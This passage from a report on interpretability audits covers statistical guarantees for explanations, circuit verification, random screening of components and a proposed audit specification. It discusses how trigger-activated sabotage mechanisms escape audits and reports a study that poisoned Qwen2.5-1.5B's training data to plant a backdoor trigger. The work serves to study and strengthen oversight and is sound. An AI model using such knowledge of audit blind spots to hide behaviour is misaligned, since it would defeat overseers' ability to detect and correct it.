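Hadad and colleagues also prove a stronger property, called patching robustness. The circuit keeps its original input while the rest of the network takes the values it would have on another input in the region, and the output must stay within δ for every such input. Proving this took up to 90 minutes per circuit. Only 33% to 63% of the circuits they found by setting the other components to zero or to their averages passed.

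Current verifiers can't handle large language models. Even if one could, the number of components would make the search slow. Trying to remove each edge of GPT-2 Small once would take 17 days at 45 seconds per attempt, the time limit Hadad and colleagues set for the main search.

| Guarantee | What it doesn't catch | Largest system tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of reruns | An error that all the runs share | A language model with a billion parameters | One full run per rerun |
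| Confidence interval | Rare effects missing from the sample | 101 features | Four times the samples for half the error |
| Stable circuit | A mistake that the search repeats on every prompt | 32,491 edges | 2.4 to 1,000 times a single run |
| Failure rate of a rule | Unrealistic test cases | 1,652 features | 59 tests for one fixed rule, millions to cover every rule |
| Proof over a region | Inputs outside the region, and differences within the tolerance | 72 components | Up to 90 minutes per circuit |

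### Why absence is harder to show than presence

One exact test can confirm that a component matters, even if a poor approximation or a guess led the auditor to it. The claim that nothing else matters covers every component the method left out, so the auditor needs an upper bound on the number of false negatives to support it. Even a proof that a small circuit reproduces the model's output isn't enough.

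A toy network from Hadad and colleagues makes this clear. It has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- *v*<sub>1</sub> copies *x*<sub>2</sub>.
- *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> both copy *x*<sub>1</sub>.
- *v*<sub>4</sub> and *v*<sub>5</sub> are both 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- *v*<sub>6</sub> is always 0.

The output is 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The two identical pairs cancel, so the output always equals *x*<sub>2</sub>. The component *v*<sub>1</sub> alone matches the full network's output for every input, which makes it the smallest possible faithful circuit. But switching off *v*<sub>2</sub> in the full network changes the output whenever *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1. An auditor who concluded from the circuit that *v*<sub>2</sub> doesn't matter would be wrong. The pair *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>4</sub>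 also reproduces the output, without using *v*<sub>1</sub>.

Patching robustness comes closer to showing that nothing else matters, but *v*<sub>1</sub> passes that test too, because the replacement values all come from the same input and *v*<sub>2</sub> and *v*<sub>3</sub> still cancel. To detect them, the auditor has to replace components one at a time or mix values from different inputs. But replacing components one at a time misses those that back each other up.

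### Screening 10,000 components

For large models, random checks are a practical way to bound the number of false negatives. The following example uses numbers calculated for this report, not results from a real audit.

An auditor wants to know which of 10,000 components matter for a certain kind of answer. Here, a component matters if replacing its activity changes the probability of the answer by at least 0.05, on average over a fixed set of prompts. A fast approximate method flags 400 components, and the auditor tests all of them exactly. The auditor also runs the exact test on 300 of the other 9,600, chosen at random, and finds that none of them matters.

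If a share *q* of the unflagged components mattered, the chance of finding none among 300 would be about (1 − *q*)<sup>300</sup>. This falls to 5% when

$$q=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.01$$

The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the approximate method missed at most roughly 100 components that matter, or about 1% of those it left unflagged. This took 700 exact tests instead of 10,000. If one of the 300 sampled components had mattered, the bound would have risen to about 150 components.

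The auditor has to draw the 300 components after the developer has fixed the list of flagged ones, because otherwise the developer could flag whatever the auditor was going to test. The auditor can also test unflagged components whose estimates look unreliable, such as those with high scores on Zhang and Wang's measure. These extra tests may find problems, but they don't count towards the bound because the auditor didn't choose them at random.

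Missing up to 100 components may be acceptable if the claim is about typical behaviour, for example that the confirmed components account for most of the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. The auditor should still check the combined effect of the unconfirmed components, because 500 effects of 0.001 can add up to 0.5. Replacing all 9,600 of them at once tests this with only one run per prompt. If the answers barely change, the claim is well supported for those prompts.

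The same bound is almost useless for a claim that no hidden mechanism makes the model sabotage code. One component could be enough for such a mechanism, and the bound allows for 100. If there is exactly one, 300 random tests would include it only 3% of the time, and 3,000 would include it 31% of the time. For a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would have to test 9,120 of the 9,600 components, which is almost as much work as testing them all.

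Testing every component might still miss a mechanism that activates only on a trigger phrase, because it may be inactive on every prompt in the audit. Replacing its activity on one prompt with its activity on another ordinary prompt then changes nothing, so even an exact test measures zero effect.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove a similar result for audits that rely on a model's predictions. If two models differ only in the weight they give to one feature, and that feature is zero in all the audit data, then their predictions on that data are identical, as is every measure of accuracy or confidence based on those predictions. The models can still behave very differently in real use when the feature is nonzero. The proof shows that such pairs exist but does not show that they are common.

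They also planted a trigger phrase in the training data of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. On clean data, the model's prediction sets (the answers not ruled out) contained the right answer 88% to 90% of the time, however much of the training data they had poisoned. But the trigger's success rate rose from 39% without poisoning to 99%.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that auditors must certify explanations as well as predictions. Part of their proposal is a limit on how unstable an explanation can be. The auditor measures how much the explanation changes under small changes to each of *n* calibration inputs, and sorts the results. Under the standard conformal rule, the limit is the result in position

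$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

counting from the smallest. A new input then exceeds the limit with probability at most α, so a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration inputs. The new input has to come from the same source as the others, which is not true of one that contains a secret trigger.

Their general point is right, but certifying explanations doesn't solve the problem. In a linear model, the slope shows the weight on the unused feature even when the feature is zero. A neural network's output could depend on the feature only when the feature exceeds 0.5, and then the slope at zero is also zero. An explanation based on slopes would miss the feature's effect, just as the predictions did. An auditor who happened to set the feature to 1 would see the effect without any explanation, but it is hard to know which of the countless possible inputs to try.

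### A specification an auditor could require

An auditor could ask for six things whenever a company offers an explanation as evidence. The table shows what they might look like for a hiring model said to make little use of ethnicity, and for the language model in the screening example.

| Requirement | Hiring model, 20 features | Language model, 10,000 components |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quantity | Shapley value of ethnicity for one applicant's score, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Average change in the answer's probability when one component takes its value from another prompt |
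| Background data | 5,000 past applicants, chosen by the auditor before seeing any results | 200 pairs of prompts, chosen in the same way |
| Random seeds | Drawn by the auditor after receiving the final model | Drawn by the auditor after receiving the list of flagged components |
| Error size and confidence | At most 0.02, with 95% confidence | Exact for the tested components on these prompts |
| Missed components | Not needed, because the claim is about one named feature | At most 1% of the unflagged components, with 95% confidence |
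| Sensitivity of the verdict | How far the estimate is from the limit of 0.05, compared with the error | Whether the conclusion would survive if 100 more components mattered |

The last row gives the error in a form a decision-maker can use. An estimate of 0.01 for ethnicity would pass. If the estimate is 0.04, the true value could be on either side of the limit. The auditor should then report the result as unresolved and take more samples, so that a company doesn't pass just because its explanation was too imprecise to show a problem.

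The auditor should also repeat the calculation with another defensible set of background data. If the verdict changes, the auditor has to explain why one set is more appropriate.

The estimate for ethnicity takes about 18,400 orderings by Hoeffding's inequality. Each ordering needs only two runs of the model, one before adding ethnicity and one after, or about 37,000 runs in total. These runs are quick with a small hiring model. The language model requires 700 tests, each on 200 pairs of prompts, or 140,000 patched runs. Testing every component would take two million runs.

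### Objections to demanding guarantees

Some may object that the money would be better spent on testing the system directly. This is often true for the hiring model, because comparing a few hundred pairs of applicants who differ only in ethnicity takes far fewer than 37,000 runs. Demanding the full specification makes sense only when the company's argument depends on the explanation. A company that finds the specification too expensive to meet can drop the explanation and offer other evidence.

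Some of the guarantees cannot be obtained for large models on any budget. If a regulator required proofs over whole regions, no developer of a current language model could comply. A developer could still report what its evidence supports, for example that it found no sabotage mechanism among the 700 components it tested, and that up to 100 others might still matter. This claim is weaker than "there is no such mechanism", so the rest of the safety case has to address the possibility that one exists.

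False assurance is a more serious problem. Readers may take 95% confidence in an explanation to mean a 95% chance that the system is safe, when it only concerns how close the explanation is to a quantity that somebody chose. The company may also choose a tolerance, region or threshold that makes the guarantee easy to obtain. Hadad and colleagues had no motive to do this, but their traffic-sign circuits earned a perfect robustness score with a tolerance that allowed the odds to change 148-fold. The auditor should therefore set these values before the company computes anything, and the tolerance should be reported next to the result.

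A guarantee can also fail by chance. If 100 honest companies each provide one estimate with 95% confidence, about five of the estimates may have errors larger than stated, and nobody can tell which ones. Raising the confidence to 99.9% for the hiring model takes only about twice as many orderings, so the extra computation is a poor excuse for accepting 95% when a mistake would be serious. For the random checks on the language model, the same increase in confidence raises the bound from roughly 100 missed components to about 220, unless the auditor tests more components.
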